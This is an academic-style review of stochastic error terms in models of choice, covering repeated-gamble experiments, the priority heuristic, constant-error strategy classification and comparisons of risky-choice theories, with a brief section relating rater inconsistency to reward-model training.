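# Modelling rater inconsistency with stochastic error terms in preference data

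## Why repeated choices differ, and what an error term does

People who face the same choice twice often choose differently the second time. Experimenters have recorded this since at least 1951, mostly with gambles for money. A model that only ranks the options predicts the same choice every time, so to fit what people do it needs an error term, which gives some probability to the option the person does not prefer. Researchers have proposed several forms of error term. Adding one is harder when the model of preference is a simple rule of thumb, because such a rule picks an option without measuring how strongly the person favours it.

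### Evidence from repeated gambles

A gamble here is a list of money amounts, each with a probability. In the spring of 1949, the statistician Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, then a doctoral student in psychology, offered gambles to ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen. In the procedure Moscati describes in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, each subject began a session with one dollar and saw a card that showed a poker-dice hand and a prize. The subject, who knew the odds, could decline or roll five dice to try to beat the hand. Subjects who beat it won the prize, which ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07, and those who failed lost 5 cents.

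Mosteller and Nogee wanted to measure utility, meaning how much a given sum was worth to a given person, so they had to find gambles about which the person was indifferent. Because nobody can observe indifference directly, they borrowed an idea from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who had argued in 1927 that a person's comparisons of two stimuli (such as the brightness of two lights) fluctuate from one occasion to the next. They made the same offer several times and counted a subject as indifferent when the subject accepted it half the time. *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) states the underlying assumption that a person who chooses many times under identical conditions will take the option with the higher expected utility (the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities) more than half the time, and will split evenly only when indifferent.

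The two experimenters concluded that preference comes in degrees and that people are less consistent than expected utility theory requires. They could not draw a utility curve for one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic.

Fifteen people playing for small change would be weak evidence by itself, but later experiments found the same thing. Wilcox (2007), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, groups these experiments by how long subjects waited between presentations. In some, days passed, so a subject's circumstances might have changed. Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, reports one of the experiments with days between presentations, using gambles built from amounts of 0, 50, 100 and 150 pounds. Hey tested whether the noise would decrease with practice. It did for some subjects, but for others it stayed high, and Hey still had difficulty identifying their underlying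 preferences.

In other experiments, only minutes passed between the repeated choices, and nothing that ought to affect them, such as the subject's wealth, changed. Wilcox reports substantial switching there too, and includes *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity* (Ballinger and Wilcox, 1997) among these experiments. Ballinger and Wilcox used common-ratio problems, in which the experimenter scales down the winning probabilities of two gambles by the same factor. They tested six restrictions that theories of risky choice place on choice probabilities. Two held up, one for pooled data and one for individuals. The restrictions on how people may differ, which give a model of pooled data its power, all failed. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring one person's error rate from the pooled choices of many people.

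A person can switch answers fairly often and still clearly favour one option. Suppose someone sees the same pair of gambles repeatedly and picks one of them with probability p each time, independently of earlier choices. The chance that they answer differently on two presentations is 2p(1 − p). Someone who picks the same gamble nine times in ten will therefore switch between two presentations 18 percent of the time, and someone who picks it seven times in ten will switch 42 percent of the time.

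Thurstone attributed inconsistent choices to errors of judgement, distraction and changes in sensitivity. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2024), in *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty*, likewise point to noise in mental processes such as memory retrieval and attention, but they add that choices could look random to a researcher even if the person made no errors. They compare this to rolling a die. Physics determines how it lands, but an observer who does not know the exact starting conditions can only give probabilities. Wilcox draws the same distinction for the error term, which can be read either as noise in how the person perceives the options or as influences that the person knows about but the researcher does not.

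A person who is indifferent between gambles can also choose differently each time without making a mistake. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) studied this possibility by showing 308 subjects from the UK and Germany 15 menus of two to four lotteries, five times each. Subjects could put off choosing at a cost. The researchers asked whether subjects learn to behave as if they had strict preferences, or whether their choices as a whole fit a person who is sometimes indifferent.

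### The priority heuristic

The oldest standard for choosing between gambles is expected value, or the average payoff. It is the sum of each amount xᵢ multiplied by its probability pᵢ, written EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ. Expected utility theory and its descendants keep the form of this sum but replace the amounts, and in some versions the probabilities, with subjective values.

A heuristic works differently. It is a simple rule that ignores some of the available information and avoids heavy calculation. Many heuristics look at one aspect at a time, an aspect being a single feature on which the options can differ, such as the smallest amount a gamble can pay. The running example in what follows is the priority heuristic, which Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed in 2006. For two gambles that each have two possible outcomes, neither of them a loss, it runs as follows:

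1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the maximum gain (the largest amount in either gamble), stop and choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 0.10, stop and choose the gamble with the lower probability of its minimum.
3. Otherwise choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

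The deciding step is the one at which the heuristic stops in a given problem. For losses, the order of the steps is the same but the preferences are reversed, so a smaller minimum loss, or a higher probability of it, is better.

The order is based partly on earlier findings that people give outcomes more weight than probabilities and try to avoid the worst outcome. To determine which aspect comes second, Brandstätter and colleagues gave 41 students in Linz four problems in which the minimum gain was always zero and the two remaining aspects favoured different gambles. In one problem, 36 of the 41 students chose a 0.50 probability of winning 500 euros over a 0.10 probability of winning 2,500 euros. Across the four problems, an average of 81 percent chose the gamble with the lower probability of winning nothing.

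The thresholds are less firmly justified. A tenth is one order of magnitude in base 10, and Brandstätter and colleagues call it a first, crude estimate. They also assume people round a tenth of the maximum gain to the nearest "prominent number", meaning a power of ten, or half or double one (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on). They do not adjust either threshold to fit data, so the heuristic has no free parameters.

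One of their examples, with data from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 experiments, shows the first and last steps. People chose between 3,000 for certain and 4,000 with probability 0.80, otherwise nothing. The minimum gains differ by 3,000, which exceeds the threshold of 500 (a tenth of 4,000 is 400, which rounds to 500). The heuristic therefore stops at step 1 and predicts the certain 3,000, which 80 percent of people chose. Dividing both winning probabilities by four makes this a common-ratio problem, with a choice between 3,000 with probability 0.25 and 4,000 with probability 0.20. The minimum gains are now both zero, and the probabilities of getting zero (0.75 and 0.80) differ by only 0.05, so the heuristic goes on to step 3 and predicts the 4,000 gamble, which 65 percent of people chose.

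Brandstätter and colleagues restrict the heuristic to difficult choices. They do not apply it when one gamble dominates the other or when the expected values are very different.

The following constructed pair meets those conditions and will serve as the standard example:

| | Maximum gain | Minimum gain | Probability of minimum | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 100, with probability 0.30 | 10 | 0.70 | 37 |
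| Gamble B | 60, with probability 0.45 | 15 | 0.55 | 35.25 |

A's expected value is 0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 10 = 37, higher than B's 0.45 × 60 + 0.55 × 15 = 35.25, but the priority heuristic picks B. The maximum gain is 100, so the threshold at step 1 is 10. The minimum gains differ by only 5, so the heuristic moves to step 2. There, the probabilities of the minimum gains differ by 0.15, which is enough to stop, and the heuristic picks B because its probability is lower. It uses the maximum gains, where A is far ahead, only to set the threshold at step 1.

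### What the error term adds

Both of these rules for choosing between A and B are core models. Following Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, one can divide any model of choice into two parts. The core model determines which option the person prefers, before any error. The choice rule, or error mechanism, turns that preference into a probability of choosing each option. The priority heuristic as published is a core model with no choice rule, so it gives B a probability of 1 and A a probability of 0. It therefore cannot explain the 35 percent who turned down the 4,000 gamble, or the five students in Linz who took the long shot. Those people may have had a different preference from the one the heuristic predicts, or they may have had the predicted preference and chosen against it by mistake. Each student answered each problem only once, so the data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

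Repeated choices carry more information, and the usual way to extract it is through the likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the choices a person actually made. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameter values that maximise this probability. Suppose a person sees A and B ten times and chooses B seven times. If the occasions are independent and θ is the probability of choosing B, the likelihood of that particular sequence is θ⁷(1 − θ)³. This is about 0.0005 at θ = 0.9, 0.0010 at θ = 0.5 and 0.0022 at θ = 0.7, where it peaks. At θ = 1 the person would never choose A, so even one choice of A makes the likelihood zero.

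Without a choice rule, the priority heuristic sets θ to 1 and expected value sets it to 0. Both have a likelihood of zero, so they are equally bad on this measure, although the person plainly leans towards B.

A choice rule makes the comparison possible. Wilcox states the condition that usually links the two parts of a model, which is that the person chooses the preferred option with probability of at least one half. Under that condition alone, the priority heuristic allows any θ from 0.5 to 1, and its likelihood is highest at 0.7. A has the higher expected value, so the expected value theory allows θ no higher than 0.5. The highest likelihoods are then 0.0022 for the heuristic and 0.0010 for expected value, so the ten choices favour the heuristic by a little more than two to one. This is weak evidence, as expected from ten choices.

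The condition does not determine how θ in one problem relates to θ in the next, and the proposed choice rules differ on this. Models in the expected-utility family assign each gamble its own value, so a choice rule can use the difference between two values. The priority heuristic assigns no such values. Its treatment of a gamble depends on the gamble it is compared with, so its predicted choices can form a cycle in which the first of five gambles is chosen over the second, the second over the third, and so on, with the fifth chosen over the first. Brandstätter and colleagues count this in the heuristic's favour because they found a cycle of that kind in people's majority choices. But anyone who wants to add an error term to the heuristic has to decide what the error should depend on.

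The choice of error term also affects how to interpret the core model's parameters. Economists often summarise a person's caution with a single coefficient of risk aversion, which they estimate by adding noise to the difference in value between two gambles. If the estimate is higher for Anne than for Bob, one would expect Anne to be more likely to take the safer gamble whenever two gambles have the same expected value but one is more spread out. Wilcox shows that the usual models do not guarantee this, and proposes a different error term to restore it.

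### Raters and reward models

The same problem arises in the training of AI systems. A rater, also called an annotator or labeller, reads two outputs that a system produced for the same request and marks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores outputs, and then use the scores to train another model. A rater comparing two answers is in much the same position as a subject comparing two gambles. One answer may be more accurate and the other easier to follow, and the rater may weigh these aspects or go by the first clear difference. Shown the same pair a week later, the rater may choose the other answer, which is self-inconsistency. Two raters may also choose differently from each other, which is disagreement and need not involve error by either. The standard reward model already contains a choice rule, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability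 of preferring one output is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Whether this rule adequately describes how raters err is the same question as for gambles, but here a mistaken account of rater error also affects the scores that train the next model.

### The possible answers

The simplest approach adds no error parameter and judges a heuristic by how many choices it predicts correctly. A constant error, which economists call a tremble, gives the person the same probability ε of choosing against the core model for every pair of options. With a strength-dependent error, as in logit and probit rules, that probability falls as the difference in value between the options grows. An aspect-specific error can differ in size from one step of the heuristic to the next, so a person might often misjudge the gap between 0.70 and 0.55 but hardly ever the gap between 10 and 15.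 In a random preference model, the person makes no errors but draws a preference anew for each choice, and so may sincerely prefer B today and A tomorrow. Developers of reward models can leave rater noise to the logistic function they already use or add terms that represent it explicitly.

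## The case for heuristics with no error parameter

Adding an error rate would give the priority heuristic its first free parameter. Defenders of parameter-free heuristics argue that a rule with nothing to adjust cannot be fitted to noise, and that it makes definite predictions before anyone has collected data.

### Why leave parameters out

Free parameters can make a model overfit, which means it captures accidental features of one sample and then predicts new cases badly. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) illustrate this in *Homo Heuristicus* with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials, curves that become more flexible as their degree increases, to random samples of 30 observations. Higher-degree polynomials fit the sampled temperatures more closely, but the error in predicting new observations was lowest at degree 4 and rose for more flexible curves.

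They explain this by dividing prediction error into three parts:

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the true pattern and the average of the curves a method would produce from many samples. Variance is how much those curves differ between samples, and noise is the part of the data that no method could predict. A model with free parameters has some variance, because a new sample changes its estimates. A rule with no free parameters makes the same predictions whatever the sample, so it has zero variance and will predict well if its bias is small.

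Heuristics can do well on this measure. Someone using take-the-best, a relative of the priority heuristic, might judge which of two cities is larger by checking clues in order of reliability and stopping at the first one that distinguishes the cities. Gigerenzer and his co-workers compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard method for weighing many clues together. On average across 20 data sets, regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best predicted new cases better.

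That result concerns questions with right answers, so it does not show that people use a heuristic to choose between gambles. Even for factual judgments, *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011), a comment on the article, disputes the claim that most people rely on such rules. Overfitting is also a weak reason to leave out an error rate. A single error rate does not change the core model, and Spiliopoulos and Hertwig call a model flexible only if its core has free parameters.

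The argument from advance prediction is stronger, as Maurice Allais's problems from the early 1950s show. In the first, people choose between 100 million for certain and a gamble that pays 500 million with probability 0.10, 100 million with probability 0.89 and otherwise nothing. In the second, they choose between 100 million with probability 0.11 and 500 million with probability 0.10. Expected utility theory requires only that a person who prefers the certain 100 million in the first problem also prefer the 0.11 chance of 100 million in the second. It doesn't predict which option anyone will take. The priority heuristic predicts a choice in each problem. In the first, it predicts the certain 100 million, because the minimum gains differ by more than the threshold of 50 million. In the second, it predicts the chance of 500 million, because only the maximum gains differ enough to matter. Most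 people make both of these choices, which together violate expected utility theory.

Brandstätter and colleagues connect this to Occam's razor. If two models are consistent with a result, the result more strongly supports the one that allowed a narrower range of outcomes.

### The 2006 contest

To test the priority heuristic on a larger scale, Brandstätter and colleagues collected 260 problems from Kahneman and Tversky (1979), Lopes and Oden (1999), Tversky and Kahneman (1992) and Erev and colleagues (2002). None of those researchers had designed their problems with the heuristic in mind.

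The best-known rival was cumulative prospect theory, which developed from expected utility theory and has five adjustable parameters. Three shape the value of money and two shape the weight given to probabilities. To guard against overfitting, Brandstätter and colleagues used parameter values estimated from one set of problems to predict choices in another. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched the gamble most people had chosen.

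| Problems | Number | Priority heuristic | Prospect theory, borrowed parameters (average) | Prospect theory, fitted to the same problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gambles (Kahneman and Tversky) | 14 | 100% | 64% | none available |
| Five-outcome gambles (Lopes and Oden) | 90 | 87% | 73% | 87% |
| Gambles against sure amounts (Tversky and Kahneman) | 56 | 89% | 79% | 91% |
| Randomly drawn gambles (Erev and colleagues) | 100 | 85% | 82% | 99% |
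| All | 260 | 87% | 77% | |

This is an impressive record for a rule with no fitted parameters. The rule also beat two other theories derived from expected utility theory, which scored 79 and 69 percent overall, and older heuristics such as always choosing the option with the higher minimum gain, which scored 49 percent.

The comparison with prospect theory depends heavily on the borrowed parameters, though. On the 14 simple problems, prospect theory scored between 50 and 71 percent, depending on which set Brandstätter and colleagues used. On the randomly drawn gambles, it scored 89 percent with one set, better than the heuristic. The drop in prospect theory's score from 99 percent with fitted parameters to 82 percent with borrowed ones looks like overfitting, but some of it may have occurred because the borrowed values came from different people facing different kinds of problem.

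The restriction to fairly close choices also matters. In a further set of 450 problems, the heuristic beat every rival by at least 16 percentage points in the quarter where the two expected values were most alike. It scored only slightly above 50 percent in the quarter where they were furthest apart and the larger was on average 5.8 times the smaller.

A high score can also come from problems in which several considerations favour the same gamble. In *One-reason decision making in risky choice?*, Hilbig (2008) separated these considerations by giving 41 participants 36 pairs of gambles, all within the heuristic's stated limits, and varying how many other considerations agreed with its prediction. In one pair, the first gamble paid 4,000 with probability 0.40 and otherwise 1,200, while the second paid 3,150 with probability 0.50 and otherwise 950. The heuristic predicts the second gamble because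 its minimum gain is less likely, but the minimum gain, maximum gain and expected value all favour the first.

Overall, 63 percent of choices agreed with the heuristic. Agreement was 19 percent when no other consideration supported the heuristic's prediction, 39 percent when one did, and 96 percent when two or three did. Gambles A and B from the standard example belong to the 39 percent group, because the minimum gain is the only consideration besides the deciding aspect that favours B.

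An error term would not fix this. Under the usual condition that a person chooses the preferred option at least half the time, errors could pull agreement down towards 50 percent but not to 19 percent. The core model must therefore be wrong, at least for these participants. Hilbig considered whether they used the same kind of rule but with the aspects in a different order. He found the best-fitting order for each person, and only one of the 41 matched the published heuristic. Even with these individual orders, agreement was just 27 percent when no other consideration supported the prediction. The sample was small and the analysis of individual orders was post hoc, but the differences are very large.

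The 2006 contest might not have revealed such a problem, since its score covered whatever mixture of problems earlier researchers had chosen. It also used majority choices, which make it easier to do without an error term. If everyone uses the same rule and follows it more than half the time in every problem, individual errors will cancel out in a large group and the majority choice will match the rule. But if people use different rules, the majority choices across problems may match few people's own choices.

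This difference seems to matter in practice. In *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), who include all three originators of the priority heuristic, acknowledge that cumulative prospect theory did better than the heuristic when Glöckner and Pachur predicted individual choices. They reply that every model deviates from the data, so the useful question is which deviates less. But comparisons have not favoured the priority heuristic as a general account, and in *How the twain can meet*, Pachur, Suter and Hertwig (2017) say that tests have given specific heuristics little support as general accounts.

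### Different models with the same score

The main objection to scoring by percentage correct is that it discards information about how strongly people favour an option. Hertwig, who helped devise the priority heuristic, raises this objection with Spiliopoulos. In a contest like that of 2006, correctly predicting a 51 percent majority counts the same as correctly predicting a 99 percent majority. Scoring individual choices instead still treats a model that gives an option a probability of 0.51 the same as one that gives it 0.99, because both count as predicting that option.

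Suppose a person sees two pairs of gambles ten times each. They choose the safer gamble nine times in the first pair and six times in the second. Two models make these predictions:

| | Pair 1: safer gamble | Pair 2: safer gamble | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's choices | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | |
| Model 1 | probability 0.9 | probability 0.6 | 15 of 20 |
| Model 2 | probability 0.6 | probability 0.9 | 15 of 20 |

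Both models favour the safer gamble in both pairs, so each predicts 75 percent of the choices correctly. But Model 1 correctly predicts in which pair the person is more consistent, while Model 2 predicts the reverse. The likelihood is therefore 216 times higher for Model 1 (0.9⁹ × 0.1 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴) than for Model 2 (0.6⁹ × 0.4 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴).

Researchers call it mimicry when models that work differently make the same predictions. Brandstätter and colleagues themselves found that the priority heuristic agreed with one version of cumulative prospect theory on 89 percent of the problems to which both applied, although the heuristic bases each choice on a single aspect and prospect theory combines all of them by multiplying and adding. Two versions of prospect theory that differed only in their parameter values agreed on as few as 60 percent. It is therefore hard to tell from predicted choices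 alone which models share a mechanism. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig suspect that models would mimic each other less if researchers compared predicted probabilities instead, though they have not tested this across a wide range of models.

They also point out that researchers often estimate a model's free parameters by one criterion and then judge the model by another. Estimation usually gives credit for nearly correct probabilities, so predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 are almost equally good. Percentage-correct scoring counts one as a miss and the other as a hit. Parameters chosen for the first criterion may not be best for the second, which could put the flexible model at a disadvantage.

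### Trying to recover a known rule

If the aim is to discover which rule a person uses, mimicry matters only if it leads researchers to identify the wrong rule. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig used a recovery simulation to test whether it does. In such a simulation, researchers generate choices from a known rule and check whether their method identifies that rule.

In each run, a simulated person chose once from each of 50 pairs of gambles. Every gamble had two outcomes, with amounts drawn at random between 0 and 100 and probabilities between 0 and 1. The person followed either expected value or maximin, which picks the gamble with the higher minimum. Before the person applied the rule, the simulation added normally distributed noise to each amount, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100.

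Eight candidate models, none with an error term, then competed to predict the 50 choices:

- expected value
- maximin
- maximax, which picks the higher maximum
- least-likely, which picks the gamble with the lower probability of its worst outcome
- most-likely, which picks the gamble whose likeliest outcome is larger
- equiprobable, which averages the outcomes as if they were equally likely
- probable, which drops the less probable outcomes and averages the rest
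- the priority heuristic

The model with the highest percentage correct won. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig repeated this 10,000 times for each rule and noise level, and recorded how often the winner was the rule that had produced the choices.

When that rule was expected value, the right model won in 97 percent of runs at a noise level of 5, 70 percent at 20, 41 percent at 50 and 26 percent at 100. Picking one of the eight models at random would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. Recovery was worse for maximin, at 86 percent at a noise level of 5, 71 percent at 10 and 50 percent at 20.

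By a rough calculation, a simulated person who follows expected value with this kind of noise picks the gamble with the lower expected value about one time in twenty at a noise level of 5, one in five at 20 and one in three at 50. At the highest noise levels, therefore, choices contain little information, and any method would perform poorly. The results at 10 and 20 are more worrying, because the person still follows the rule most of the time at those levels.

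The heuristics that wrongly won were often quite unlike the true rule. When the true rule was noisy expected value, the most common wrong winners were the most-likely and probable heuristics, which are equivalent when a gamble has only two outcomes. At the two highest noise levels, even maximax and maximin sometimes won, although both ignore probabilities. When the true rule was noisy maximin, the most common wrong winner was the priority heuristic, whose first step also compares minimum gains. A good score for the priority heuristic could therefore come from people who look only at the minimum gain and sometimes misjudge it.

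Spiliopoulos and Hertwig describe the simulation as relatively simple. They added noise only to the amounts because many of the heuristics ignore probabilities. They recommend further simulations with other ways of drawing gambles, other kinds of error, and flexible models such as cumulative prospect theory. Drawing gambles at random also produces many lopsided pairs that Brandstätter and colleagues would exclude from the priority heuristic's range. The results show that error-free models can lead researchers to the wrong rule. Because none of the eight candidates had an error term, the results don't show how much better models with error terms would have done on the same 50 choices.

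### When prediction is the only goal

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig concede that a heuristic with no free parameters may be adequate, and even preferable, if the goal is solely to predict choices. It needs no data, so it can be used for a new problem immediately. For prediction alone, it may not matter whether the heuristic succeeds by mimicking the rule people actually use.

They qualify this by saying that if people use different heuristics, or one person switches between them, a researcher needs data to estimate how often each is used. The best-fitting orders varied among Hilbig's participants, which suggests that this will be common. A forecaster could still apply one heuristic to everybody, but would then predict the majority at best.

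A parameter-free rule also does not predict how large the majority will be. Brandstätter and colleagues admit that the priority heuristic does not predict choice proportions, but they suggest that it can rank them if one assumes that an earlier stop produces a more lopsided split. The data fit this ranking. In the simple gambles, the average choice proportion was 85 percent when the heuristic stopped at step 1, 83 percent at step 2 and 72 percent at step 3. In the five-outcome gambles, the proportions were 75, 66 and 54 percent. The ranking is the same in both sets, but the percentages differ, and they cannot be calculated in advance from the heuristic. A forecaster who needs the percentages has to estimate at least one quantity from choice data.

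Leaving out the error term can also put heuristics at a disadvantage. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig point out that researchers may have rejected some of them because of choices that were only errors.

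## The case for one constant error rate

The simplest way to model error is to assume that, in every problem, a person follows the core model with probability 1 − ε and chooses against it with probability ε. If ε is 0.20, someone who uses the priority heuristic picks gamble B over gamble A 80 percent of the time. The same person picks the certain 3,000 over the 0.80 chance of 4,000 equally often. Yet the minimum gains in that second choice differ by six times the heuristic's threshold, while the probabilities that decide between A and B differ by only one and a half times the threshold.

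A constant error rate suits the priority heuristic, which predicts a choice but gives no measure of how much better one gamble is than the other. The predicted choice is all that a constant error rate requires. A researcher could build a measure of the difference from the gap between the gambles at the deciding step, but that would be a further assumption about how people think.

The model also predicts that a person who sees the same pair twice will give different answers with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which is 32 percent when ε is 0.20. This probability does not depend on which gamble is better under the core model, so the switching rate should be the same for every pair. An experimenter can check this without knowing what rule the person uses.

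### Estimating the error rate

Suppose a person makes 50 choices and 40 of them match the heuristic. If errors are independent, the log-likelihood is

ln L = 40 ln(1 − ε) + 10 ln ε

The log-likelihood is highest when ε equals the share of mismatches, 10/50 = 0.20, where it is −25.02. For someone who guesses every time, it is 50 ln 0.5 = −34.66. The difference of 9.64 means that the choices are about 15,000 times more probable under the heuristic with errors than under guessing. The estimate of ε is less certain. Its standard error is about 0.06, so a true rate of 0.10 or 0.30 would not be very surprising.

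Researchers normally require ε to be at most 0.5. Without this limit, a heuristic that matched only 10 of the 50 choices would fit as well as one that matched 40, because its ε could be set to 0.80. The person would then usually be doing the opposite of what the heuristic recommends.

Carbone and Hey (1999) point out in *Which Error Story is Best?* that, with that limit in place, the best constant-error model is the one whose core model makes the fewest wrong predictions. So if every candidate predicts a definite choice in every problem, adding a constant error to each leaves their ranking by percentage correct unchanged. Adding one would not have helped in Spiliopoulos and Hertwig's recovery simulation, which compared eight error-free rules by percentage correct.

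Researchers can still compare the error rate with guessing, and with models that predict guessing in some problems but not others. They can also use it to check whether a person's errors are spread as evenly across problems as the constant-error model requires.

### Sorting people by strategy

The psychologists Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer built a method on these advantages in 2003. Hilbig and Moshagen (2014), in *Generalized outcome-based strategy classification*, explain it with a task in which people judge which of two cities is larger. There are four clues, such as whether a city has an international airport. When a clue distinguishes the cities, it points to the larger one 90, 80, 70 or 60 percent of the time, depending on the clue. The researcher chooses types of problem on which the strategies disagree:

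| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clues favouring city A | 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Clues favouring city B | 4 | 2 and 3 | 4 |
| Take-the-best (follow the best clue that distinguishes them) | A | A | A |
| Weighted adding (weight each clue by its reliability) | A | B | A |
| Equal weights (count the clues) | A | B | guess |

Each person answers many problems of each type. The researcher fits every strategy to that person's answers with one error rate for all types except those where the strategy predicts a guess. For those types, the error rate is fixed at 0.5.

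In Hilbig and Moshagen's example, a person sees each of the three types 100 times and chooses option A 80, 70 and 60 times. Take-the-best matches 210 of the 300 choices, more than the other strategies, and its estimated error rate is 0.30. But a constant error rate of 0.30 implies that the person would choose A about 70 times for each type. A standard goodness-of-fit test rejects this (p is about 0.008), and the other strategies fit worse, so the method leaves the person unclassified. Counting matches would have classified them as a user of take-the-best.

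If several strategies pass the test, the researcher chooses the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of free parameters and n is the number of choices. In the 40-of-50 example, the heuristic with its one error rate scores 53.95, and guessing, which has no free parameters, scores 69.31. The heuristic's lower score is the better one, even with the penalty for its extra parameter.

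Bröder and Schiffer regarded ε as the rate at which people fail to carry out their strategy, through tiredness or a slip of the finger. Such errors should be about equally common in every type of problem. Researchers who use the method usually reject a strategy if its error rate exceeds 0.30 or 0.40, though there is no agreed limit. Even 0.30 seems high for slips of the finger. Somebody who guessed on 60 percent of the problems, and whose guesses contradicted the strategy half the time, would be expected to have the same error rate.

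*Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically* (Glöckner, 2009) describes the method as unbiased and useful in practice. However, choices alone cannot separate two strategies that predict the same choices, so Glöckner's extension adds measures such as response times and confidence ratings. The method also works for preferences, where no answer is correct. For example, *On the role of recognition in consumer choice* applies it to individual people's choices between products.

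More seriously, the method can fail to recognise the right strategy if the error rate is not constant. Bröder and Schiffer had tested it on simulated people who used weighted adding and erred 10 percent of the time, and it identified 99 percent of them correctly. Hilbig and Moshagen repeated the test with 1,000 simulated people who also used weighted adding but erred more often when the weighted totals were close. These people followed the strategy with probability 0.88 in type 1, 0.60 in type 2 and 0.77 in type 3. The method identified fewer than 30 percent of them correctly, left 67 percent unclassified and assigned the rest to the wrong strategy.

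To solve this, Hilbig and Moshagen added a version of weighted adding whose error rates can differ between types, provided that they never exceed 0.5 and are higher when the totals are closer. The BIC is too crude to compare this version with the others because it measures a model's complexity only by counting parameters. The new version has three error rates, as many as a model with no restrictions, but it permits only 1/48 of the combinations of error rates that the unrestricted model does.

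They therefore used minimum description length, which penalises a model more heavily the more sets of choices it could fit. The penalty depends on the highest likelihood the model could achieve for each set of choices the person might have made, summed over all such sets. With this criterion, the expanded method correctly identified 97 percent of simulated people, including those with constant errors.

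Bayes factors, which Michael Lee applied to strategy classification in 2016, deal with flexibility in another way. They use a model's average likelihood over all its possible parameter values instead of its likelihood at the best-fitting value. In the 40-of-50 example, if every ε from 0 to 0.5 is equally plausible beforehand, the Bayes factor in favour of the heuristic over guessing is about 4,300. This is lower than the earlier 15,000 because the average includes error rates that fit the choices badly.

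Hilbig and Moshagen also tried both methods on 79 real people, who each made 96 choices between fictitious products using ratings from four experts. When only constant errors were allowed, more than a third of the participants remained unclassified. The expanded method left three unclassified and classified a clear majority as using weighted adding with varying errors. This is good evidence that errors were not constant for most of these people. It is weaker evidence about users of heuristics, because participants could see all the ratings at once, which makes weighing them easy.

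A similar experiment with 104 people produced a closer result. In *Formalizing and Comparing Psychologically Plausible Models of Multiattribute Decisions*, Heck, Hilbig and Moshagen compared the strategies using Bayes factors and a form of minimum description length. Both criteria assigned 78 percent of participants to weighted adding, but one assigned 46 percent to the constant-error version and 32 percent to the varying-error version, while the other reversed these figures. Among the few people who used take-the-best, constant error did better than a version in which errors increase with the number of steps.

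### Comparing theories of risky choice

The best-known use of a constant error rate in economics is in Harless and Camerer's *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories* (1994). Earlier tests had usually counted the responses consistent with each theory and ignored any pattern in the inconsistent ones.

Such counts leave out the direction in which people switch between gambles, which matters in the common-ratio problems with 3,000 and 4,000. Expected utility theory allows a person to take the safer gamble in both problems or the riskier gamble in both. Suppose that 100 people answer both problems and 35 of them take the safer gamble in one and the riskier gamble in the other. A simple count would give the theory a score of 65 percent. Under constant error, however, someone who obeys the theory gives a mixed answer only by erring in exactly one problem, and is equally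 likely to err in either, so the two kinds of mixed answer should be about equally common. A split of 18 to 17 would fit expected utility with errors, but a split of 30 to 5 would not. If the 30 had chosen the safer gamble first and the riskier one second, they would have followed the pattern that the priority heuristic predicts.

Harless and Camerer developed a maximum likelihood method that uses this information and can combine results across studies. They applied it to 23 data sets with several thousand choices and looked for the theories that best balanced fit and simplicity. They selected four: expected value, expected utility, prospect theory and mixed fanning, in which people become more cautious and then less cautious as the gambles improve.

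Harless and Camerer found that the best-fitting theory depended heavily on whether the two gambles in a pair had the same possible outcomes. Expected utility fitted poorly when the outcomes differed and better when they were the same. A certain 3,000 and a 0.80 chance of 4,000, for example, have different possible outcomes, since only the second gamble can pay nothing.

These results depend on the assumption that all subjects have the same error rate on all questions. People surely differ in how careful they are, and Ballinger and Wilcox's results are evidence against this kind of restriction.

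Carbone and Hey therefore compared error mechanisms one person at a time. They used data from 80 subjects who answered the same 100 questions in two sessions several days apart. After each session, the experimenter picked one question at random and played out the subject's chosen gamble for real money. Carbone and Hey fitted nine core models to each subject's answers, once with a constant error and once with a strength-dependent error that adds normally distributed noise to the difference in value. They did this for each session separately and for both together, fitting 4,320 models in total.

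The better error mechanism depended on the core model. The combined data gave these results for four of the nine:

| Core model | Subjects for whom constant error fitted better | Subjects for whom strength-dependent error fitted better |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 52 | 28 |
| Expected utility | 34 | 46 |
| Regret theory (people anticipate regretting the option they passed up) | 17 | 63 |
| Rank-dependent utility (people distort probabilities according to how the outcomes rank) | 48 | 32 |

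Carbone and Hey then penalised each model for its number of parameters and ranked all 18 combinations of core model and error mechanism for each subject. Rank-dependent utility with constant error came first for 25 of the 80 subjects, far more than any other combination. But across each subject's whole ranking, strength-dependent models did significantly better for 32 subjects and constant-error models for 21. Chance alone would have produced about four significant results in total. They concluded that looking for one error mechanism that is best for everyone would be seriously misleading.

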